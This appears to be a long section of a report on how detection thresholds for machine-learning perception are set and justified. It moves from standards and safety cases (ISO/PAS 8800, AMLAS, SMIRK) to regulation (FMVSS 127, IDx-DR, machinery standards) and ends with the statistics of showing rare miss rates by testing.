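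Two clauses deal directly with thresholds. Clause 8.6 covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and clause 9.5.5 covers metrics, measurements and threshold design. ISO's free preview shows only their headings. According to the table of contents, each clause is about a page long, and the introduction rules out detailed product requirements, so neither is likely to list acceptable miss rates.

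BSI, the British national standards body, has published a worked example that paraphrases many of the requirements. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, developers must

- trace each safety requirement for the AI system to a requirement from the vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of error;
- justify that these refined requirements are reasonable for achieving the original ones or for preventing errors;
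- tell the team responsible for the larger system if the AI system does not fully meet a requirement, or meets it only for some inputs;
- give every test of an AI component pass/fail criteria.

A developer who follows these rules has to choose thresholds and defend them, but may choose any value that she can defend.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also relies on safety cases. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), an argument is valid under UL 4600 if every claim is supported by evidence that is based on objective facts. An unjustified threshold would fail this test only if the developer had claimed that the threshold was strict enough.

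AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives more detailed instructions for the machine learning component alone. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and installation in the vehicle. Developers who complete them have 34 items of evidence and standard argument patterns to put them in. AMLAS includes example numbers, but developers must choose their own.

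### BSI's stop-sign example

In BSI's example, a camera network finds stop signs for an automated car on British roads. Hawkins, who also helped develop AMLAS, uses it to illustrate a single pass through the process, so the numbers are not recommendations, but they show how hard each step is to justify.

The example starts with a vehicle-level safety analysis that determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins does not give the number. He then sets three requirements for the network, combines them in one score, and requires that score to hold in different weather and light.

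| Requirement | Reason given | What a reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Detect signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres | The car needs several detections and enough distance to stop comfortably | The car's speed and braking, and how misses are distributed |
| Limit false detections, with a figure of 99% per frame | Needless stops can cause rear-end collisions | One clear meaning, and a limit on needless stops |
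| Place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position | The car might obey a sign meant for another road | The distance between signs that the car could confuse |
| Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 | One score covers all three requirements | A demonstration that 0.90 is enough for each of them |
| Keep that score in rain, fog, glare and similar conditions | The network must work throughout the ODD | A link between the test images and real weather |

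The 80 metres could be calculated as a stopping distance. With half a second's delay and gentle braking at 3 m/s², a car can stop within 80 metres from about 74 km/h. From 60 mph (97 km/h), the limit on many British country roads, it would need about 133 metres. Hawkins explains that the distance depends on maximum speed and worst-case braking but gives no values for either, so nobody can check the 80-metre figure.

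The 95% figure is harder to justify because the requirement does not specify whether it applies to each sign or to the average over all signs. An average of 95% would allow the network to miss one sign in 20 completely. If the car met 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and could safely miss one of them, such a network would miss ten.

The requirement on false detections can be read in two ways. It says that where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". An engineer might read this as a limit on frequency, so that the network must correctly report nothing in more than 99% of these frames. At 20 frames a second, that still allows up to 720 false detections an hour. If these detections were independent and the car stopped only after three in a row, it would stop needlessly about once every 14 hours.

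Another engineer might read the 99% as a confidence score, meaning that the network must never report a non-existent sign with a score above 0.99. A network that reported a non-existent sign in every frame with a score of 0.98 would then comply. Hawkins is discussing how to limit false detections, which favours the first reading, but two test teams could follow the wording and reach opposite conclusions about the same network.

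### One score for three requirements

Hawkins treats mean average precision as a weighted combination of the three requirements and suggests choosing a limit that balances them acceptably. He says the developer must justify this limit against all three. That would be difficult, because a good result on one requirement can hide a failure on another.

Suppose a network finds 90% of all labelled stop signs before its first false detection and never finds the others. Its average precision for stop signs is 0.90, so it passes. But no decision threshold would let it detect signs in more than 90% of frames, and the first requirement is 95%.

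A network could have an average precision of 0.95 and still report too many false signs, because average precision does not depend on the decision threshold, which developers could set too low. Testing on images that almost all contain a sign also reveals little about how the network behaves on long stretches of road without any.

The score also measures position as overlap in the image, not as distance on the road. Suppose the software uses the size of a sign's box to estimate how far away the sign is. A predicted box with the right centre but only half the right area has an IoU of 0.5, which many evaluators accept as a match. With that box, the software would place a sign that is 40 metres away at about 57 metres. For the estimate to be within 1.2 metres, the box's area would have to be correct to within about 6%. Hawkins says that the developer must calculate distances from the video images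 to make this connection, but the example does not include the calculation.

Developers could avoid these problems by testing the three requirements separately, at the decision threshold that the car will use.

### Fog and other difficult conditions

The network must keep its score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. Hawkins's data set contains about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, or roughly 1,200 images of each kind on average. An average-sized set of stop-sign images could not cover every combination even if each image showed a different one. Some combinations cannot occur in practice. Hawkins fills gaps with artificially altered images, but the evidence then depends on how closely those images resemble real weather.

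For fog, the selected network keeps a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins does not say how far a driver could see in such haze, or whether it matches the "high" fog in the requirement. He says verification must show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the example contains no results from drivers.

The haze result is still useful to the vehicle team. If the ODD includes thicker fog than the network can handle, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developers to report this. The vehicle team can then restrict the car to lighter fog, an option Hawkins mentions. This is a practical advantage of arguing each case, because a missed threshold can lead to a narrower ODD instead of pressure to relax the threshold.

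### Where SMIRK's thresholds came from

Example numbers can easily turn into real requirements. SMIRK's 93% accuracy target comes from an illustration in the AMLAS guidance. The team then tested it, first in a feasibility study and later in system tests. Most of the other thresholds also have a history:

| SMIRK requirement | Origin |
|---|---|
| 93% accuracy within 80 metres | An example in AMLAS |
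| At most 7% of pedestrians missed per frame within 50 metres | Inspired by a 2019 paper by Henriksson and colleagues |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres | Inspired by the same 2019 paper |
| In 99% of five-frame sequences, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed in more than one frame | Adapted from requirements for an earlier pedestrian detector |
| Position correct to within 50 centimetres | Adapted from the earlier detector |
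| At least ten frames a second | Faster processing would barely shorten the braking distance |

Like the frame rate, the range has a physical justification. SMIRK's network examines an object only if the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. At the maximum speed of 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in that time, just under the 80-metre range. Borg and colleagues took the four-second limit from an earlier system and checked it against braking distances at different speeds. They offer no comparable calculation for the 93% or the 7%.

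The limit on five-frame sequences restricts runs of misses, which BSI's example does not. For most realistic patterns of error, it is also stricter than the 7% limit. If a network missed 7% of frames independently, about 4% of its sequences would contain at least two misses, four times the permitted share. To comply, it would have to reduce its per-frame miss rate to about 3.3%. A network that missed 7% of pedestrians for whole sequences would exceed the sequence limit by even more.

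SMIRK and the stop-sign detector also have different limits on false detections. SMIRK's limit is 0.1% of images, while Hawkins allows up to 1% of frames if the 99% refers to frequency. Both limits could be reasonable, because SMIRK always brakes with full force, whereas a car can usually stop gently for a sign. This supports the view that a threshold only makes sense within its own system, although neither document includes a calculation of how many rear-end collisions its limit would cause.

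Borg and colleagues chose SMIRK's decision threshold to satisfy the limit on false positives. With the threshold set at a confidence score of 0.448, the network produced false positives in 0.1% of 27,843 validation images, or about 28. They could not raise the threshold freely because SMIRK also has a limit on misses.

Engineers from another company in the project, who had not helped develop the network, tested it on separate images. The network had trained on three simulated adults, and the test used a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The engineers also examined groups such as children and running pedestrians separately. For the complete braking system, the team selected 38 scenarios that covered every pair of conditions, such as a particular speed with a particular distance, and repeated them with small random changes.

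Borg and colleagues conclude that they have sufficient evidence for SMIRK's machine learning component, but insist that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They also report that a second network, meant to recognise unfamiliar objects, was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off within ten metres. Some detections counted as false positives were boxes drawn too small or too large around a real pedestrian, and braking would have been correct.

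SMIRK operates on one straight road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian at a time. Even so, its safety case is large. A safety case for city driving would need far more evidence, and developers would find it much harder to show that they had considered every important condition.

### Choosing a threshold the system already meets

One objection is that developers who set their own thresholds can choose ones their networks already meet, even without being dishonest. A team that tries out a borrowed number in a feasibility study, as SMIRK's did, learns whether its prototype can reach that number, and may be tempted to keep it if the prototype can. The finished argument would look the same whether the team had derived the threshold from the hazard or from the prototype's test results.

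Developers can also meet a sound-looking threshold in a way that defeats its purpose. In Patel and Jung's experiment, the cut-offs that still met the limit on wrong detections after conditions changed discarded most of the correct detections. Each correct detection discarded is a real car missing from the planner's input. A detector that reports nothing makes no wrong detections. Patel and Jung therefore want developers to report, alongside every such result, the share of correct detections they keep.

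Safety cases have also failed in practice. Habli and colleagues support them but acknowledge that they can become a paper exercise. A review highlighted this danger after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues also report that critics complain of little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that time pressure, complex software and AI-generated documents can produce arguments that look coherent even though nobody properly understands the system.

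One reply is to derive the threshold before anyone knows the network's score. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes such a top-down method, which starts from the safety of the system and works towards the performance the network needs. This makes it harder to adjust the requirement to match the result, but developers would still need the inputs that make thresholds difficult to calculate.

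Independent review is another reply, and its value depends on what the reviewers examine. Hawkins requires people outside the development team to create the verification data, and SMIRK had independent testers. Both arrangements help to establish whether a network meets its threshold, but not whether the threshold is strict enough. Inspectors examined SMIRK's requirements and added two, but these inspectors came from the organisations that ran the project. An outside assessor would have had less reason to accept a 7% miss rate because it was convenient.

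Reviewers also need to know which parts of an argument to doubt most. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, marks six "assurance claim points" where a developer must separately argue that the main argument can be trusted. At one of them, the developer must show that the performance required of the network is sufficient for the safety of the whole system. This is claim A in the earlier example, so a developer who copied a threshold from elsewhere would have to admit it or leave a visible gap in the argument.

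Two other claim points concern the test itself. The developer must show that

- the test images can reveal the faults that matter;
- they represent the conditions of use;
- reaching the test target goes together with the required real performance;
- the result also holds for inputs that nobody tested, including those with unknown causes of error.

Burton and colleagues show why such questions are useful, using a pedestrian detector trained on CityPersons. They identified internal signals that responded to the lower half of a pedestrian's body. In 383 images from Munich, ten of these signals were active 80% to 85% of the time when the legs were visible, but only 5% to 25% of the time when the researchers covered the legs. This gives a reviewer a specific reason to ask for more test images of people behind parked cars or prams, which the miss rate alone would not have done. It does not prove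 that the network misses people whose legs are hidden.

Other researchers want to express confidence as a number. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to calculate how weaknesses in the data or test coverage affect confidence in a claim. The 2026 method based on subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and updates it while the system is in use. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) addresses how to combine confidence across the parts of an argument. According to Patel and Jung, *CUBICS* (2026) estimates performance for each driving situation and weights each estimate by how often that situation occurs.

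These calculations can show that an argument is weaker than it seems. If an argument depends on five claims, each independently 95% certain, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. Someone then has to decide whether 77% is enough, which requires another acceptance threshold.

Independent reviewers face the same difficulty. They can reject an argument without a general number if a step is missing, as when a developer cannot explain how she got from a permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles to a threshold of 95% of frames. But if a developer supports every step and openly accepts ten times as many deaths as her competitors, reviewers can reject her threshold only by applying a limit on harm that she did not choose.

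## Setting common thresholds by regulation or standard

A regulator can set the limit that independent reviewers lack. If every manufacturer must reach the same number in the same test, a product that meets only its developer's unusually lax threshold will fail, however carefully the developer has argued for that threshold. Buyers can compare products on one scale, and no company gains by choosing an easier pass level. A number is also easier to enforce than an argument, because an inspector can repeat the test.

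The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety agency, reached this view after trying voluntary measures. In 2016, 20 manufacturers with more than 99% of the American market for cars and light trucks promised to make automatic emergency braking standard, and about 90% of the new vehicles built in 2022 had it. The manufacturers kept their promise, but the test they had chosen was undemanding. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) points out that the promise covered only low speeds, while the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 40 km/h.

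NHTSA also publishes safety ratings, which reward safer cars without banning the others. About 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control and rear-view cameras when these features counted towards the ratings but were not required by law. The agency is unsure whether ratings would spread pedestrian braking as quickly as braking for other vehicles, because pedestrian braking protects people outside the car. This is a strong reason for a legal minimum, since pedestrians cannot choose which cars they encounter.

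### Limits on a network and limits on a whole product

A common threshold can apply to a network's indicators, such as its miss rate, or to the behaviour of the finished product. The choice can change which product passes. Suppose one car's detector misses 10% of pedestrians per frame, but never the same pedestrian in consecutive frames, while another's misses 5%, but misses the same pedestrian for many frames in a row. A limit of 5% per frame would reject the first car and accept the second, although the second is more likely to hit somebody. A test that counts collisions would probably rank them correctly.

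A behavioural test also avoids many of the settings that change a detection score. For example, testers can check whether a car has touched a mannequin without choosing a minimum IoU. UN Regulation 157, which includes a model driver, sets behavioural thresholds for lane-keeping systems.

Each track test needs a vehicle and time to set up, so testers can cover only a small number of conditions. By contrast, a developer can run a detector on 100,000 labelled images overnight, before the car exists. A failed track test also doesn't show whether the network, the tracking software or the brakes caused the failure.

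### The American rule for automatic emergency braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, tests the behaviour of the vehicle. It applies to nearly all new cars and light trucks. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises the main speeds. A vehicle must

- brake automatically at up to 145 km/h (90 mph) when it is about to hit a vehicle ahead;
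- brake automatically at up to 73 km/h (45 mph) when it is about to hit a pedestrian;
- avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 100 km/h (62 mph).

In further tests, some in darkness, the vehicle must not touch a pedestrian mannequin. There are also tests for needless braking. In NHTSA's 2023 proposal, most of which became the final rule, the driver also pressed the brake in the 100 km/h test, and the highest test speed without driver braking was 80 km/h.

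The rule contains no miss rate or detection range, but engineers can derive a range from it. With half a second's delay and a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car at 80 km/h needs about 52 metres to stop behind a stationary vehicle. The manufacturer can choose any combination of sensors and software that detects the vehicle in time.

Contact is a simple criterion that leaves little room for dispute. But a touch at 3 km/h then counts the same as a collision at 60 km/h, which could kill a pedestrian when the touch almost certainly would not. A limit on impact speed would reflect the danger better, but someone would have to decide which impacts are acceptable.

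American law requires a vehicle safety standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. NHTSA based its reasons on those conditions rather than starting from an accepted accident rate. The tests include darkness because the agency found that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. In its trials, many vehicle models from 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided the vehicle ahead and the mannequin, even at higher speeds than its existing procedures required.

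The agency then compared costs and benefits. It expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. The cost per equivalent life saved, a measure that also counts injuries, was between $550,000 and $680,000. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at $11.6 million, so the rule would be worthwhile on this measure even if it cost seventeen times as much. This shows that the rule is better than no rule, but not that 100 km/h is a better limit than 90 or 110.

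### The proposed delay to 2031

Manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, and in November 2024 the agency made only small changes. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. The association considers the 100 km/h no-contact requirement unrealistic, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

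On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal, so the original dates stand unless the agency adopts it. The proposal also clarifies how far test speeds may vary and adds a procedure for checking that the car detects a malfunction and warns the driver. NHTSA has asked for data on whether the requirements are practicable and on the danger of unexpected braking.

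The agency's main reason is that, in preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. This need not contradict the earlier trials, because although many models could pass in 2020, a legal minimum requires every new vehicle to pass reliably. The notice, which Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes, warns that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which they then could not sell.

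Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. NHTSA estimated that the braking requirement would save 362 lives a year, so a two-year delay could lead to about 720 more deaths if no vehicle complied early. The real figure would be lower, because the agency expected many vehicles to comply before the deadline. A common threshold cannot guarantee protection until it applies, and regulators are cautious about applying one because they have the power to ban a car.

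### Sensitivity and specificity goals in eye screening

In medical imaging, thresholds have been set on the indicators of IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy. This disease damages the blood vessels of the eye and can cause blindness. The software decides without a doctor whether a patient should see an eye specialist. Its two main indicators are sensitivity (also called recall), the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears.

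In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on people with diabetes at ten American clinics. Before the trial, they set goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. They enrolled 900 people and analysed the 819 with complete results. Specialists at a separate reading centre used more detailed images to determine who had more than mild retinopathy.

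| Indicator | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The software exceeded both goals. The evidence is stronger for specificity, because its whole interval lies above the goal. Only 198 participants had the disease, so the interval for sensitivity is wider and includes values below 85%.

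Because both goals were set in advance, the developers could not lower the pass level after seeing the results. They also could not pass by referring everybody, which would have met the sensitivity goal but reduced specificity to zero. The software also had to work on ordinary photographs, and it produced a result for 96.1% of participants. This proportion matters because a system that rejected every difficult image could score well on the rest.

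A sensitivity of 85% means missing 15 of every 100 patients with the disease. The same miss rate would be alarming in a driverless car's pedestrian detector. It is easier to defend in screening, because many people with diabetes otherwise skip their eye examinations, the disease usually develops slowly, and a later screening may catch cases that an earlier one missed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018 and created a category for similar software, but did not turn the trial's goals into a general minimum. Its rule for retinal diagnostic software, 21 CFR 886.1100, requires manufacturers to measure sensitivity, specificity and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, with confidence intervals and under the expected conditions of use. A manufacturer that analyses several images from one patient must justify treating them as independent, an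 assumption that makes per-frame results look better than they should.

Later products can reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Earlier results therefore become an informal benchmark, although the FDA can still consider whether a different balance of errors is acceptable. This system mainly standardises the indicators and how to measure them, while the pass level is decided for each application.

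### Sensors that protect people from machines

Factories have long used light curtains and laser scanners to stop a machine when somebody comes too close. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, has five performance levels, from a, which allows up to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, to e, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁷. Every manufacturer uses the same scale, but engineers choose the level for each hazard on a machine according to how badly it could injure someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way.

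IEC TS 62998 is a Technical Specification for sensors that protect people, including newer types that have no standard of their own. It relates a sensor's ability to detect people to the safety performance the machine needs. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues applied the specification to a learned detector in a laboratory at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. Three ceiling cameras watch a robot arm, which must stop when a person approaches but may continue when an automated vehicle passes.

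The detector was assigned performance level b after a risk assessment. This level requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. In a test on 2,520 frames containing 7,532 labelled people, the detector missed 1,897 people, or about 25%. The images included many difficult cases, such as people partly or fully covered, so the miss rate in ordinary work might be lower.

To bridge the gap, the researchers considered combining successive frames, so that the robot stops if the network detects the person in any of them. If misses were independent, the chance of missing somebody in nine frames would be

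0.2518⁹ = about 4 × 10⁻⁶,

which is below 10⁻⁵. Kurzidem and colleagues stress that the calculation is valid only if the frames are statistically independent and the network has no systematic weaknesses. Their own images show that it has some. A worker who crouches to tie a shoe, or whose body is hidden behind a box, looks much the same nine frames later.

The calculation also compares a probability for one group of nine frames, 4 × 10⁻⁶, with a limit on the rate per hour. If one person approaches the arm each hour and the network has exactly nine frames to detect her, the detector causes 4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour and meets the limit. If ten people approach each hour, it causes 4 × 10⁻⁵ and exceeds the limit. If one approach in 1,000 involves someone the network never detects, one approach per hour is enough to cause 10⁻³ dangerous misses per hour, a hundred times the limit.

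Waiting for more frames also takes time. At 20 frames a second, nine frames take 0.45 seconds. The researchers assume a worker walks at 1.6 metres a second, and so would come 72 centimetres closer to the arm in that time. They have to allow for that distance as well as the distance the arm travels while stopping.

Kurzidem and colleagues started with a common threshold but could not derive a definite limit for the network from it. They call such a derivation impossible and recommend improving the system through repeated rounds of testing. In the first round, they added a conventional motion detector as a backup, which may help when a worker wears unusual clothing but less when a worker keeps still.

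The EU Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. It sets broad safety goals and leaves tests and threshold values to standards, as Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) explain in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*. Using AI person detection as an example, they find that existing machinery standards may not fully cover such methods. The performance levels are well established, but how to derive an acceptable miss rate for a neural network from a given level is therefore still an open question.

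### Reflective clothing in the IIHS tests

A fixed test shows how a product behaves under the test's conditions. IIHS changed those conditions in a 2025 experiment, *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*. Its researchers drove 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. They varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothes, from plain dark clothing to reflective material like that on road workers' uniforms.

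The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%. The Subaru hit it once. These figures cover every combination of clothing and lighting, so they do not isolate the effect of reflective material. But the Honda and the Mazda had trouble with reflective strips that make a person easier for human drivers to see. One plausible explanation is that the strips appear in the image as a few bright bars, and that the networks' training data included few people who looked like that.

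The result is worrying because road workers, police officers and ambulance crews wear such clothing when they have to stand in traffic. The Subaru's result shows that the problem could be solved with equipment already on sale, so a rule requiring tests with reflective clothing could have made the other manufacturers solve it.

FMVSS 127 specifies the mannequin's size, posture, appearance and radar reflection so that different laboratories get the same result. The more precisely a rule specifies the mannequin, the less a pass reveals about people who look different. The experiment shows that detection can depend heavily on a detail such as reflective clothing, which a test designer might reasonably have left out. It does not show that a compliant car would fail with such clothing, because none of the three cars had to comply with the rule.

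### Products built to pass the test

Manufacturers can also exploit a fixed test deliberately. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Something similar could happen with a neural network without any intention to deceive. If the law specifies one mannequin, engineers have a good reason to add thousands of images of it to the training data. The network may then detect the mannequin better than it detects people, and nobody could discover this by reading the code. The team could also tune the braking for the speeds in the test and neglect the speeds in between.

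Regulators can respond by varying the test. FMVSS 127 already requires braking at speeds beyond those in its no-contact tests, although a general duty to brake is harder to check than whether the car made contact. An authority could also publish a range of speeds, clothing, body shapes and lighting, then draw the test conditions from it at random on the day. If a car failed under 10% of the conditions in that range, 20 random draws would have an 88% chance of revealing at least one failure. If it failed under 2%, the chance would be only 33%, so random tests are better at exposing broad weaknesses than narrow ones.

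A completely secret test would be harder to game but less fair, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and cannot do so responsibly without knowing what the law requires. A reasonable compromise is to publish the range of test conditions but keep the conditions selected from it secret. The easiest way to prepare is then to build a car that works throughout the range.

Hidden images could serve the same purpose for a threshold on a network's indicators. The authority would have to replace the images regularly to stop developers from fitting their networks to them. The IDx-DR trial avoided such fitting by recruiting new patients, whose photographs nobody could have used for training.

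### Numbers that become outdated

NHTSA's evidence that its rule was practicable came from 2019 and 2020 models. If the deadline moves to 2031, the rule will take full effect more than ten years after those cars were built. By then the speeds it sets may be too easy for most manufacturers, or still too hard, as tests of 2025 models suggest. Changing them would require another long procedure and perhaps another lawsuit.

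A legal minimum can also discourage improvement if companies stop improving once they meet it. Ratings are meant to reward companies that exceed the minimum, and an agency can revise them without taking cars off the market. But these revisions can also be slow. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking to its five-star ratings for the 2026 model year, but postponed the change by a year after manufacturers complained about missing test procedures (Shepardson, 2025).

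Software can also change after approval, so the product in use may no longer be the one that passed. The FDA lets manufacturers of AI-based devices submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A threshold in such a plan applies to every later version, so it remains useful longer than a certificate from a single test.

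These measures reduce obsolescence but don't remove it. Letting each developer update her own threshold would be faster, but it would remove the protection against developers who lower theirs. Combining a legal minimum with ALARP would keep some pressure on companies to improve after they have met the minimum.

### One number for different uses

The objection about context applies most strongly to limits on a network's indicators, as SMIRK's reliance on a driver illustrates. Medical results also vary with context, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the IDx-DR trial, about 24% of participants had the disease. With the trial's sensitivity and specificity, roughly 75% of the patients referred in such a group would have it. If only 10% of patients had the disease, 51% of those referred would have it.

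Behavioural limits are less sensitive to the design of the product. A car with poor detection and excellent brakes can take the same mannequin test as a car with the opposite strengths, and the test doesn't need to account for how much each car relies on detection or braking. But the conditions of use still matter. A shuttle that never exceeds 20 km/h doesn't need a test at 80 km/h, and a car that will drive mainly near schools needs more tests with child mannequins than a motorway truck does.

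Performance levels for machinery show how common thresholds can serve different uses. The standard defines the scale, and the risk assessment determines which level a machine must meet. This leaves a manufacturer some room to argue for a convenient level, but much less than if it could also define the scale. Regulators could set up a similar scale for vehicles, with stricter tests for those without a driver.

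Even a suitable set of limits may be incomplete. Wolny and colleagues point out that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the EU AI Act contains a structured argument that a product meeting its requirements is safe. They suggest that a safety case could fill this gap, even where standards exist. A manufacturer would then have to pass the common test and explain which dangerous situations it leaves out, such as a worker wearing reflective clothing.

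### Driving systems without a separate detector

A limit on missed pedestrians can only be applied to a system that reports pedestrians, and some driving systems do not. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia (2016) trained a network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. The network learned from recordings of human drivers' steering, without labels for lane markings or other road users. Engineers call such a system end-to-end because one trained model covers the whole path from sensor data to driving.

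If such a car drives towards a pedestrian without slowing, an evaluator cannot tell from its output whether it failed to detect her or detected her and planned badly. The car outputs no bounding boxes to compare with labels, so precision, recall and miss rate do not directly apply. A regulator that required a miss rate of at most 5% would have to ban or exempt these systems.

Developers can try to recover a list of objects by training a small additional network on the main network's internal signals. If the additional network detects a pedestrian, the information was present inside the system, but the part that plans the path may not have used it, so a good score from the additional network is weak evidence that the car will brake. If the additional network misses a pedestrian, the main network may still have represented that person in some other form.

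Other designs keep some intermediate outputs. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, which has modules for tracking objects, mapping the road and predicting movements, all trained together to improve the planned path. An evaluator can score the tracked objects. But the modules also pass each other long lists of learned numbers that contain more information than the tracked objects' bounding boxes, so the planner may respond to an object missing from the tracking output or ignore one included in it.

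Thresholds on vehicle behaviour avoid these difficulties. Under FMVSS 127, a tester can assess an end-to-end car the same way as one with a separate detector, because the tester only needs to check whether the car touches the mannequin. The rule would also still apply if a change in software design made today's detection metrics obsolete. NHTSA is considering a similar approach for automated driving in general and plans to identify driving competencies that it can assess in objective, repeatable tests.

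The drawback is the loss of cheap tests on labelled images, which matter most for rare conditions and small groups of people. Developers can partly replace them by editing recordings, for example by adding a pedestrian in a wheelchair and checking whether the planned path changes, but this does not show whether the car would stop in time. Aich and colleagues also found only a moderate relationship between scores on recorded data and driving in simulation for this type of system. A regulator would therefore still need to test how the car drives, on a track or in a simulator, under far more conditions than the few that today's rules specify.

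## Whether testing can show that a threshold is met

A threshold is useful only if testers can find out whether a network meets it. This is true whether it comes from a risk budget, a comparison with human drivers, a safety case or a regulation. Testers observe a sample of encounters and estimate from it how often the network will fail in the rest. A few hundred encounters will expose a detector that misses one pedestrian in twenty, but a threshold for a driverless car concerns much rarer misses, which take a much larger sample to measure.

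### The rule of three

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance that it completes n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95% confidence, which means that a detector worse than the threshold would pass the test at most 5% of the time. They therefore set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

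p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss probability is about 1% after 300 encounters without a miss. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, and reaching the limit of one in 100,000 from the worked risk budget takes about 300,000. At one critical encounter per 100 hours, 300,000 encounters take 30 million hours of driving.

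A detector that only just meets the threshold will almost certainly fail such a test. The table gives the chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss.

| True miss probability | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

Testers can allow some misses if they enlarge the test. To support the same bound of one in 10,000, they need about 47,000 encounters if they allow one miss and 63,000 if they allow two. They must choose the size of the test in advance, because a team that keeps extending it until the result looks good will pass too many bad detectors.

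Sample size also matters for modest requirements. In an example from Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a network recognises 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. The institute lowers this estimate to 96% to allow for the small sample, and to about 95% after adding uncertainty about the network's confidence scores. A cautious engineer would therefore assume a miss rate of about 5% instead of 2%.

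### Frames from the same recording

The rule of three counts independent trials, and consecutive video frames are far from independent. Statisticians can correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number in each sequence, and ρ is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same sequence. The correlation is 0 if errors in different frames are unrelated, and 1 if the network always misses either every frame in a sequence or none.

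With 10,000 frames in sequences of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, the effective size is

10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 198.

A tester who found no misses and treated the frames as independent would claim a miss rate below 0.03%. With the equivalent of about 200 independent frames, the bound is 1.5%, fifty times higher. The formula is a rough guide because it assumes that errors are equally correlated between any two frames in a sequence, while real errors are usually most alike in neighbouring frames.

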